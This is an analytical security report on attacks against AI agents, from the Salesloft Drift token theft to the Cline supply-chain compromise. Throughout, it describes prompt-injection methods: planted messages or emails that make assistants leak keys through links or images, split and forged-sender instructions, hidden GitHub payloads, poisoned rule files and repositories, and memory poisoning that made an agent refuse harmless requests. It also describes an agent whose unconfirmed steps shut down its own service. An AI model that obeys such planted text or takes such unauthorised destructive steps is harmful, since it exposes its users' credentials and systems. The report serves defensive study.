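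The break-in started at Salesloft, months before any customer lost data. From March to June 2025, someone had access to the company's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft disclosed this in September but did not explain how the intruder got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

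From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the main aim was to collect credentials. The attackers then searched the copied records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

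Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and listed the types of records there. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare handled its support cases, counted its accounts and contacts, and checked how much data Salesforce would let them request. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, they came back on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

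The attackers mostly took ordinary customer data, such as contact details, subject lines and correspondence about technical problems, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put secrets in support requests, but some had done so. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. A chat window might need to create a new record when somebody asks for help, but the token also allowed exporting the text of old support cases, which a chat window has no obvious need to do.

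Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Google says the attacks stopped then. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the thefts had affected it, and formally notified affected customers on 2 September. A customer who had pasted another company's password into a support ticket could have gone 16 days without knowing that a thief had it.

Estimates of how many organisations were affected vary. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop there were "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), whereas Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's number probably includes many organisations that may have lost data but never said so publicly. Its researchers said the attack reached so many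 organisations because one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, and the attackers used a program to repeat the theft for each one.

The thefts also went beyond Salesforce. Salesloft at first wrongly told customers that they were safe if they had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only the mailboxes that somebody had connected to Drift, so in this case the limits on the token did restrict the damage. Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the attackers took tokens for Slack, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, and OpenAI. Google confirmed the use of only the Salesforce and email tokens, so the theft of Slack tokens does not show that the attackers read any Slack messages.

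The attackers used stolen tokens and did not steer Drift's model, so this was an attack through an AI agent only in a loose sense, although news coverage often described it that way. Any other product with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The case is therefore evidence about what connectors can reach, not about how easily a model can be fooled. Attackers with valid tokens also often go undetected because they stay within the access that the user already has, according to Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack, whom Krebs on Security cites.

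Nobody has firmly identified the thieves. A Telegram channel with about 40,000 subscribers claimed responsibility, but Larsen saw no compelling evidence of this. It is also unclear what the attackers gained. In late August, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the credentials found in the records, but that was only days after the thefts. Cloudflare expected the attackers to use the material against the victims' customers.

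### Slack AI and EchoLeak

The Drift attackers needed tokens to read private records, but in August 2024 the AI security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could sometimes get private messages out of Slack by interfering with a search run by the messages' owner.

In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key in a private channel. The attacker, an ordinary member of the same Slack workspace, posts a hostile message in a new public channel with nobody else in it. Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both messages, and the model follows the instructions in the attacker's message. It shows the developer what looks like a request to log in again, with a link whose address contains the key. If the developer clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's server.

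The attacker never had access to the private channel, and the developer did not have to join the public one. Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, so the developer would have had trouble tracing the link. In a second demonstration, Slack AI answered a question about one person's messages with a phishing link. SC Media notes that in both cases the attacker needed access to the same workspace and had to get the victim to click. That rules out most strangers but not a disgruntled employee or someone who has stolen an employee's login.

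PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because any member can search public channels and "This is intended behavior." Slack's reply did not address what PromptArmor had shown, which was that a public message could make Slack AI reveal a private one.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the flaw as a way to phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed. The patch may have stopped the model from following such messages, or it may only have stopped the model from producing such links, which would leave the underlying weakness in place.

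By the day of the report, Slack had also begun to include uploaded files in Slack AI's answers. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought hostile text in a PDF would probably work as well as a message. If so, an employee could bring the attack in by uploading a document from outside, and the attacker would not need a Slack account.

The user may not have to click the link either. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that chat apps fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a preview. If a compromised chatbot posts a link with private data in the address, fetching the preview can send that data out. Developers can turn off previews for the messages their apps post. A later section covers this and other limits on outbound traffic.

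EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025, required neither an account nor a click. Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's email, files and chats. Anyone could start the attack by sending the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could pull in that email together with internal documents. The model then put internal data into the address of an image, which loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected.

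EchoLeak is more worrying than the Slack AI attack because almost any company accepts email from strangers. The evidence for each is a researcher's demonstration, with no figure for how often the attack would work.

### Instructions in several pieces

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates for agents that work with email, Slack and GitHub. The attacker controls some of the messages or files the agent reads, but not the user's request. The attacker's goals include sending data to an outsider, damaging somebody's reputation and deleting things. The researchers split the attacker's instruction into two incomplete parts within a long text and left the agent to combine them. An automated search revised the wording after each failure, with up to 129 attempts per case.

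This worked in 69.8% of the email cases and 55.0% of the Slack cases, averaged over seven models. The same kind of search with the instruction kept in one piece worked in 31.7% and 15.9%. The attack exploits agents' ability to collect scattered information and act on it, which is what people build them to do. The agents still completed the user's original task about half the time, so an owner would not always notice that something had gone wrong.

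The table gives each model's attack success rate across email, Slack and GitHub together.

| Model | Instruction in one piece | Instruction in two parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% |

The averages are a poor guide to any one agent, since most of the attacks failed against GPT-5.6-Luna and nearly all succeeded against Gemma-4-31B. Four of the seven models are fairly small, with about 14 to 31 billion parameters, so a company that uses a leading model may do much better than the average. Newer models are not always safer, though, as GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4.1 against whole instructions but worse against divided ones.

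The attack relies heavily on automated search. A version that split instructions without adapting them to the target succeeded only 5.1% of the time. To adapt the instructions, an attacker has to try them on a copy of the victim's agent and see which tools it calls. That is realistic for a product anyone can buy, but harder for an agent that a company has built for itself. The test covered only three user tasks each for email, Slack and GitHub.

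### Forged senders

An attacker can also give the agent false information about who wrote a message, without including an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Claude Code connected to Slack. An ordinary workspace member posted a message containing text that looked like a separate message from the channel's administrator. When the user asked for a summary of the channel, the agent attributed the attacker's words to the administrator. ChatGPT and Claude similarly misidentified the sender of an email.

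Slack had recorded the real author correctly, but the model had to infer from the text where one message ended and the next began. Even text that only roughly imitates the message format can mislead it.

The forgery matters because people's instructions often depend on who sent a message. An owner might tell an agent to act only on requests from the finance director, which is sensible advice for a human assistant. But if the agent mistakes an attacker's message for one from the director, it can do what the attacker wants while following the rule.

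Choi and colleagues give no success rate for the Slack and email demonstrations. They measured forgery separately in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks involving email, Slack, cloud files, banking and travel. An agent running GPT-5.2 fell for 49.1% of 108 forgeries, 16 of them in Slack tasks, but obeyed only 0.2% of 935 hidden instructions. In a simpler test without a full agent, the researchers asked six models questions about records such as emails and calendar entries. Each model fell for the forgeries 31% to 43% of the time. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

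Developers have evidently made progress in training models to ignore instructions in other people's messages, but that training does little to protect against false data. The 0.2% is also limited reassurance, because those 935 attacks came from an existing collection and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.2. When Lee and colleagues tuned ordinary one-piece instructions against its predecessor, GPT-5.1, almost half succeeded.

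### Which senders an agent trusts

CLAWSAFETY, by Wei and colleagues, has the test setting closest to an ordinary office. Its 120 cases cover five lines of work, including finance, law and healthcare, each with its own files, colleagues and message archives. In a third of the cases, the attacker sends an email that appears to come from a trusted colleague and sits among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. With OpenClaw as the agent, these emails succeeded 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75% against GPT-5.1. Running the agent's tools in isolation, as NemoClaw does, did not help against these emails, which succeeded 58.3% of the time against Sonnet.

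While building the tests, the researchers noticed that the agent's response depended heavily on the sender. Requests for data worked best when they seemed to come from a team lead or direct manager. The agent scrutinized requests from a chief financial officer more closely, treated automated messages with suspicion, and rejected unknown senders whatever they wrote. These observations are not measured rates, and one of the paper's examples complicates the ranking: a treasurer of equal rank got the data, while the higher-ranking financial officer did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent was judging whether that particular person would plausibly make that request.

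That is roughly how a careful employee would decide. It gives useful protection against strangers, but much less against an attacker who has searched the archive and knows who normally asks for what.

The study counted a theft as successful if protected data appeared in a report or a draft email, even if it never reached the attacker. By this measure, data theft succeeded 65% of the time against Sonnet, but Sonnet never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address. GPT-5.1 did so in around 60% of the cases that tested for this. The researchers revised the emails through five rounds of failures before they found a design that worked consistently, so the success rates apply to a persistent attacker who knows the workplace well, not to the average phishing email.

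None of the three studies includes the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. Their workplaces are also simulated, with no colleague who could confirm that a request is real. A real company's mail system would block some messages with forged senders before they reached the agent, but it would probably let through a message that an attacker sent from the manager's account using the manager's agent.

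## Running system commands

A connector lets an agent do only what the connector's developers built it to do, such as searching messages or creating a support case. An agent with a command line can do almost anything a person typing at the same computer could do, including things the agent's owner never anticipated.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why some tests are failing. The model writes a tool call containing a command. Depending on its settings, the surrounding program may compare the command with a list of forbidden ones, ask the developer for approval, or run it immediately. To run the command, the program has the operating system start a new process.

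Every process runs under a user account, normally the same one as the program that started it. When a command opens a file or stops another program, the operating system checks whether that account has permission, but not where the instruction came from. So if an agent running under a developer's account turns a stranger's text into a command, that command has the same permissions as one the developer typed.

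### The user account sets the limit

The choice of model affects how often attacks succeed, but the account the agent runs under determines how much damage a successful attack can do. If the agent runs as root, an attacker who gets a single command past even a very careful model can take over the machine. Restricting the account to one project folder limits the attacker to that folder, even if they completely control the model.

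Some attacks don't need to fool the model. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw AIR Security researchers disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did not verify that the plug-in code they loaded was the version a marketplace had reviewed. The stolen-token flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, also let attackers run commands without fooling the model. A more restricted account would have reduced the damage in both cases, but a better model would not have helped.

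The account's permissions restrict the agent only on its own computer. A credential in a file the account can read can open other systems, as one did at PocketOS. An attacker can sometimes also move to a more powerful account on the same computer, either by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or by using the employee's administrator rights. Many developers have these rights because they often need them to install tools.

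### Laptops, containers and build servers

On an employee's laptop, an agent usually runs under the employee's own account, so its commands can open the employee's documents, browser data, login keys and the code of every project on the machine, including those the agent isn't working on. The laptop may also be connected to the company's internal network. It stays in use for years, so anything an attacker installs can keep running for a long time.

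A container has its own file system, so commands inside it can't normally open the employee's browser data or other projects. The attacker gets the folders shared with the container and the credentials passed into it. That can still be a lot, as O'Reilly's exposed OpenClaw servers showed. Deleting the container removes most of what an attacker has installed, but not changes to shared folders.

A build server usually starts a fresh machine or container for each job and deletes it afterwards. That machine holds few personal files, and a program an attacker hides there may last only minutes. But the job's credentials may let the attacker change the project's code or publish a new version of its software to every customer. The Johns Hopkins demonstration showed that strangers can use public projects to steer agents running in these jobs.

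In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but agents receive, and found 43 attacks. Of these, 24 targeted the project's own agent, usually one that sorts new bug reports, and 19 tried to steal secrets. In July 2026, for example, a bug report for Google's Gemini coding agent contained hidden instructions to copy the project's GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it. The instructions named the agent's real command tool, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's setup.

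That is about one attack per 3.3 million items, although the search did not cover attacks in visible text. Some were probably researchers' tests, since six sent data to services that researchers favour for testing. Most of the attacks were still online in November. Some of these were in reports the projects had closed, but an agent could still read them.

*GitInject* (2026) tested eleven attacks on live build pipelines, using agents from four providers. The main weakness was that the agents treated instruction files in a proposed change as guidance from the project's operators before anyone had approved the change. Restricting the agents' tools stopped the tested thefts that relied on a command line, but the attacker could still influence an agent's assessment of a change or run up the project's bill.

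### What a command line adds

An agent's logs and settings contain the credentials that have passed through it. With a command line, an attacker can also search any file the agent's account can read for credentials the agent has never used. The attacker can search those files for messages too. If an email program keeps copies on the disk, the agent may be able to read them without an email connector.

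An attacker can also use commands to install their own software, which runs without the model and so isn't limited by the model's refusals. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the security company Forever Security found a file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran, but it could not find out how the file got there.

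An agent's settings and memory are usually files too, and an attacker can change them if the agent's account can write to them. *Taming OpenClaw*, a March 2026 security analysis by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, demonstrated two ways to do this. In one, hostile text led OpenClaw to add a false rule to its memory file, after which it refused harmless requests for C++ programs in later sessions. In the other, OpenClaw created a fake weather skill and gave it priority over the real one, so an ordinary weather question ran the attacker's version.

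An attacker can use system commands to create a scheduled task, a new user account or an extra login key, and deleting the agent removes none of these. The attacker can also destroy data, because an account that can save a file can usually delete it. Someone who only wants to cause damage therefore doesn't need to find a password or steal any data.

### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell* (September 2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured how readily coding agents run an attacker's commands. They built a test system called AIShellJack and used it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two popular code editors with built-in agents.

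The attacks were in rule files, which developers download to tell an agent which coding style to follow. The researchers took five such files, matched each with a real software project, and added one hostile instruction at a time. They asked each editor to improve the project's code according to the rules. Both editors could run any command without asking for approval.

The 314 hostile instructions, or payloads, came from a public library of test attacks that companies use to check their security software. They covered 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Most described an action in plain words, such as creating a new user, and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers removed words like "steal" from the descriptions, as a real attacker would.

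In Cursor's automatic mode, where Cursor chooses the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The table gives the average for six of the eleven attack categories.

| Purpose of the attack | Payloads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the computer and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damage data or disrupt the system | 20 | 83.0% |
| Gain higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
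| Obtain credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
| Keep access to the computer | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

These figures depend on a fairly lenient definition of success. A program compared the commands the agent ran with the ones the researchers expected. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command matched, or if a smaller part matched and went beyond routine setup. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% correctly, but that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share held for every project, the top rate of 84.1% would fall to about 75%.

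Attacks also counted when the attacker gained nothing, such as when a search for passwords found none. The 68.2% for credentials therefore measures how often the agent searched for them or tried to extract them. The number of passwords an attacker would actually get depends on what the account can read.

Attack success depended on the editor as well as the model. On one of the projects, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73.9% or 76.8% of the time in Cursor (the paper gives both figures) and 41.1% in Copilot. Copilot was more resistant, but its agents still searched for unprotected credentials, the easiest secrets to take, in 19 of 28 tests. They attempted credential dumping in only 3 of 18.

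Changing the developer's request made little difference. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 succeeded with each of five requests. The attacker's wording mattered much more, and two of the weaker versions succeeded once or not at all. Developers therefore can't protect themselves by phrasing their requests carefully.

The researchers ran each test only once, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Automatic approval made the attacks easier, but many developers do use it. Switching off the command tool would not be enough by itself, because an agent can still write harmful code that the developer later runs.

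### Poisoned repositories

An attacker can also put harmful code directly into a project and wait for an agent to run it. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 20 real software projects. In each project's setup or test files, they hid code that would send a system file to a server they controlled. They then gave coding agents ordinary tasks, again without requiring approval for commands.

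Here an attack counted as successful only if the server received the data, a much stricter test than AIShellJack's. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. The last two rates were probably lower because the agent was less likely to run the poisoned files.

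The agent warned the user in 34.9% of the installation runs but in only 9.4% of the test runs, where it often read the poisoned test file and ran it anyway. Zhu and colleagues think the agent treated setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have lost the data, and might not have read the file first.

Written security rules helped little. Agents instructed not to run unverified code, or to ask before contacting the internet, gave warnings more often than agents without added instructions (14.8% versus 10.5%), but the attack succeeded almost as often (22.3% versus 22.6%). The warning often came after the code had run.

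Very short requests reduced the success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The paper attributes this in one place to the agent exploring the project more thoroughly, and in another to the agent doing less. The second explanation fits the paper's example better, because after a short request the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and never reached the poisoned test.

The researchers also compared products, without any added skills or rules.

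| Product and model | Running tests | All four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 23.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 6.6% |

Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 barely changed the rate, whereas running GPT-5.4 in OpenCode instead of Codex cut it by about two-thirds. But a product can also score well by completing fewer jobs. OpenCode completed fewer than Codex, and the paper lists no completed jobs for Claude Code in 610 runs. Either the test failed to record Claude Code's successes, or the agent often stopped before it reached the harmful code.

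### Newer models

Recent models are much better at ignoring hostile instructions. The Decoder reports that in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the model in the poisoned-repository study.

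A model's resistance to attack can vary with the setting. VentureBeat describes tests in which Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five models, using imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra never did what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller and faster model, complied in eight cases, four of which involved running commands. Luna had resisted most of the email, Slack and GitHub attacks in the study by Lee and colleagues, so resisting attacks in one setting doesn't mean a model will resist them in another. Small models are cheap to run,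 which gives project owners a reason to use them for agents that read every new bug report. Opus 5.5's safety also had a drawback, since it gave no answer to 22 of the 43 reports and so would not have sorted them.

Other results are much worse. *CARI* (2026), published in October, found average attack success rates of 93.7% against three general-purpose models and 96.5% against two models specialised for code. Attacks that installed untrusted software or deleted the record of the agent's actions succeeded every time on every model. In July, Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed that a project with no obvious signs of tampering could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's commands, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that got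 past Claude Code's automatic approval of commands 80% of the time, by Rehberger's estimate.

The type of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,525 trials on five coding agents with five models. Attacks that used hostile instructions succeeded at most 2.18% of the time, while attacks that led the agent through ordinary development commands, each harmless on its own, succeeded 96.59% of the time. The researchers built the second kind from flaws and techniques already known to work, so the 96.59% figure describes well-prepared attacks. Current products resist hostile instructions better than those of 2025 did, but there is much less evidence of progress against attacks in which each step looks like part of the job.

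### Harmless steps that add up

Commands affect one another because they run on the same computer. One command may save a file or change a setting, and another may run that file or use that setting, possibly hours later. Together they can cause harm even if neither looks dangerous on its own.

Deng and colleagues had the AI agent OpenClaw write a few short pieces of text to files, which did no damage. Together the pieces formed a script. When a later request triggered it, the script used up the computer's processing power and OpenClaw stopped responding.

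The other example had no attacker. A user told OpenClaw that a suspicious visitor had been detected and asked it to eliminate the risk completely, without stopping for confirmation. The agent examined the network connections and tried to block two addresses, but the firewall tool was not installed. It then tried and failed to tighten its own security settings. Finally, it tried to restart its main service. The normal method didn't work, so it shut the service down and tried to start it by hand. The service did not come back, and the user lost access to the agent.

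Deng and colleagues describe this as a basic inspection request that grew into unauthorised changes. That description is slightly unfair, because the user had asked for more than an inspection and had told the agent not to seek confirmation. Still, the user presumably did not want an outage, and each step was a reasonable response to the previous one's failure. Each example is a single demonstration, so they don't show how often such sequences occur.

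A filter that checks one command at a time probably would not have stopped either sequence before the last step. It could block every command that writes a script or restarts a service, but coding agents need to do both in their normal work. Deng and colleagues recommend checking each command together with the commands before it. This would catch more attacks, but it is harder to do well because agents also write a file and then run it when they test a program.

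Permissions can block a command even when nothing has recognised the sequence it belongs to as harmful. In the outage, OpenClaw could not change its security settings because the settings file was outside the folder it was allowed to write to. The same restriction would have stopped an attacker. But the agent had permission to shut down its own service, and it caused the outage by doing so.

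## How one compromised agent leads to other systems

An attacker who finds a credential on the agent's computer may be able to use it to enter another computer, which has stored credentials of its own. For example, the attacker might find a server password in old messages, log in, and run commands there to find a key to a third system, which may have another archive to search. The Salesloft Drift thieves were partway through this process when they searched stolen support cases for cloud keys.

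Security engineers call the spread from one compromised system to others lateral movement. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of seven stages in attacks that begin with a prompt injection. In the 36 studies and incidents the paper examines, the early attacks went through three stages and some recent ones through five. Krebs on Security reports a warning from the firm Orca Security that an intruder already inside a company's network can plant text in fields that a trusted agent will read, then use the agent's access to go further.

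### Counting the systems in reach

An agent's reach is easiest to work out on a graph. Each node is a system, and an arrow runs from one node to another if control of the first gives an attacker what they need to enter the second. The agent's reach is every node you can get to from it by following arrows.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used graphs like this to study office networks when intruders started from an ordinary PC. A computer can act for whoever is logged in to it, so an intruder who took over one machine could use an administrator's login there to take over others, then repeat the process from those. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, the intruder could have started from almost any machine.

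Suppose a company gives an agent access to its chat, its email, a code host (the site where the company keeps its software) and a test cloud account. Years ago, employees pasted the passwords for the production database and the build server into chat, and the build server holds the key to the production cloud. The agent can therefore reach seven systems, including three that the company didn't give it access to.

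The table shows what several changes would do. The damage score gives the production database and production cloud 10 points each and everything else 1 point.

| Change | Systems in reach | Damage score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 25 |
| Remove the agent's access to email | 6 | 24 |
| Remove the cloud key from the build server | 6 | 15 |
| Replace the two passwords and keep the new ones out of chat | 4 | 4 |
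| Remove the agent's access to chat | 3 | 3 |

Removing the agent's chat access cuts off chat and every system reachable through it, while removing its cloud key protects only one system. To reduce the agent's reach, it therefore makes sense to start with the links that many paths run through, which are often close to the agent. Replacing the passwords protects nearly as much as removing chat access and lets the agent keep doing its job.

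The answer changes if the company mainly wants to protect its production cloud. Suppose an old email also contains the build server's password. If the company removes chat access, the attacker can still go through email to reach five systems, including the production cloud. Removing the cloud key still protects the production cloud, however many messages contain the password. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, compares choosing which access to remove to a minimum cut, the standard mathematical problem of finding the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points.

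A large company's graph is too big for a person to analyze by eye. Dunagan and colleagues built a program that proposed changes based on their effect on the whole network, and an administrator accepted or rejected each one. Being able to reject changes matters because people need some of the links to do their work. The accepted changes took a few hours of an administrator's time and cut the number of machines from which an attacker could launch a large-scale attack by 96%.

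Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, add the chance that an attacker gets in at each point. Their score is

$$\sum_x p(x) \sum_{v \in \mathrm{Reach}(x)} w(v)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that an attacker takes over $x$ during some period, and $w(v)$ is the harm from losing system $v$. If the agent in the example has a 5% chance of compromise in a year, it contributes 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. A well-isolated server with the same reach and a 0.1% chance contributes 0.025. Taipale and Lainio conclude that the likeliest entry points should control little of value. They were writing about services that issue credentials to one another, but the rule suits agents well, because an agent that reads strangers' email is a likely entry point.

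### What the count leaves out

The attacker reaches all seven systems only if every link works. In practice the attacker may never find the right message, or the password may be out of date. If each of the three credentials in the example had an independent 50% chance of working, the attacker would still reach the four systems the agent can open directly. The attacker would also have a 50% chance of reaching the database, a 50% chance of reaching the build server, and a 25% chance of reaching the production cloud, which requires two credentials to work in a row. On average, the attacker would reach 5.25 systems instead of seven.

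The graph also leaves out time. Ngo points out that links appear and disappear as people log in and out, so a plan based on one day's graph gets worse over time. Ngo therefore also measures response time, the time between an intruder setting off a decoy and taking over the main administrator account. The graph can show the same reach for two companies even if one would have a week to react and the other ten minutes.

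AI may shorten that time even for attackers who have no agent inside the company. Krebs on Security describes an intruder who gave a commercial AI service a map of a victim's internal network and working credentials, then asked for a step-by-step plan to get into more systems. Amazon, which reported the case in February 2026, thought the intruder had limited technical skill. The intruder tended to give up on well-defended targets and look for easier ones.

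A compromised agent can reach some systems without holding credentials for them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two layers of connection between agents. The first covers shared credentials and tools, and the second covers which agents can supply text that other agents read. Through the second layer, a compromised agent can ask another agent to do something, and the other agent does it with its own legitimate permissions. If the agent in the invented example can message a finance agent that pays invoices, the payment system may be an eighth system within reach, and a map of credentials would not show it.

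*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes two cases from a study by Shapira and colleagues. In one, someone impersonated an agent's owner in a different channel just by changing a display name. In the other, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to rely on a document that outsiders could edit. Later changes to the document led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to send unauthorised emails.

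An attacker can also reach the agent through another compromised account. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw for the identity-management company Okta. In one scenario, an attacker has taken over the Telegram account the owner uses to give the agent orders, and so gains access to everything the agent has. An owner mapping these connections would probably start at the agent and forget to include a personal chat account.

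### The Cline case

Cline is an AI coding assistant with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to respond to new bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run system commands through a shell. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

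The agent could read the project's code and reply to reports, but it had no permission to change the code or publish a release. However, it shared temporary storage with a job that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job trusted the files in that storage and held publishing tokens. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that these tokens could also publish the regular version of Cline, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher or the package and do not separate nightly releases from regular ones.

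The agent acted on a stranger's bug report, the nightly job relied on storage the agent could write to, the marketplaces accepted the nightly job's tokens, and developers trusted whatever the marketplaces offered as Cline. Each of these arrangements looks fairly ordinary by itself, but together they gave anyone with a GitHub account a way to reach the computers of Cline's users.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a substantive reply. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The exposed token stayed active, and Cline missed it because the management page it checked showed no active tokens. The next day somebody wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working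 Cline tokens. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the token let the attacker bypass Cline's release process. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), but it stayed available for about eight hours.

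Likhith counts roughly 4,000 downloads, which grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats as a count of computers. Downloads also include automated build systems and repeat installs, so the package may have reached fewer than 4,000 developers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the package did not start the background service OpenClaw uses to take commands. Likhith warns of a lasting back door, but that would require the service to be running. But the attacker had access to much more than they used. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the same path led to the tokens for Cline's editor extension,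 which updates automatically for many users. Cline says it replaced those tokens properly on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

The attacker's identity is unknown. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traces the attack to a bug report filed on 28 January with instructions for the agent in its title. The attacker had apparently copied them from a public test project of Khan's, twelve days before Khan published anything. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The agent is still the most likely route, and the only one that Cline's account describes.

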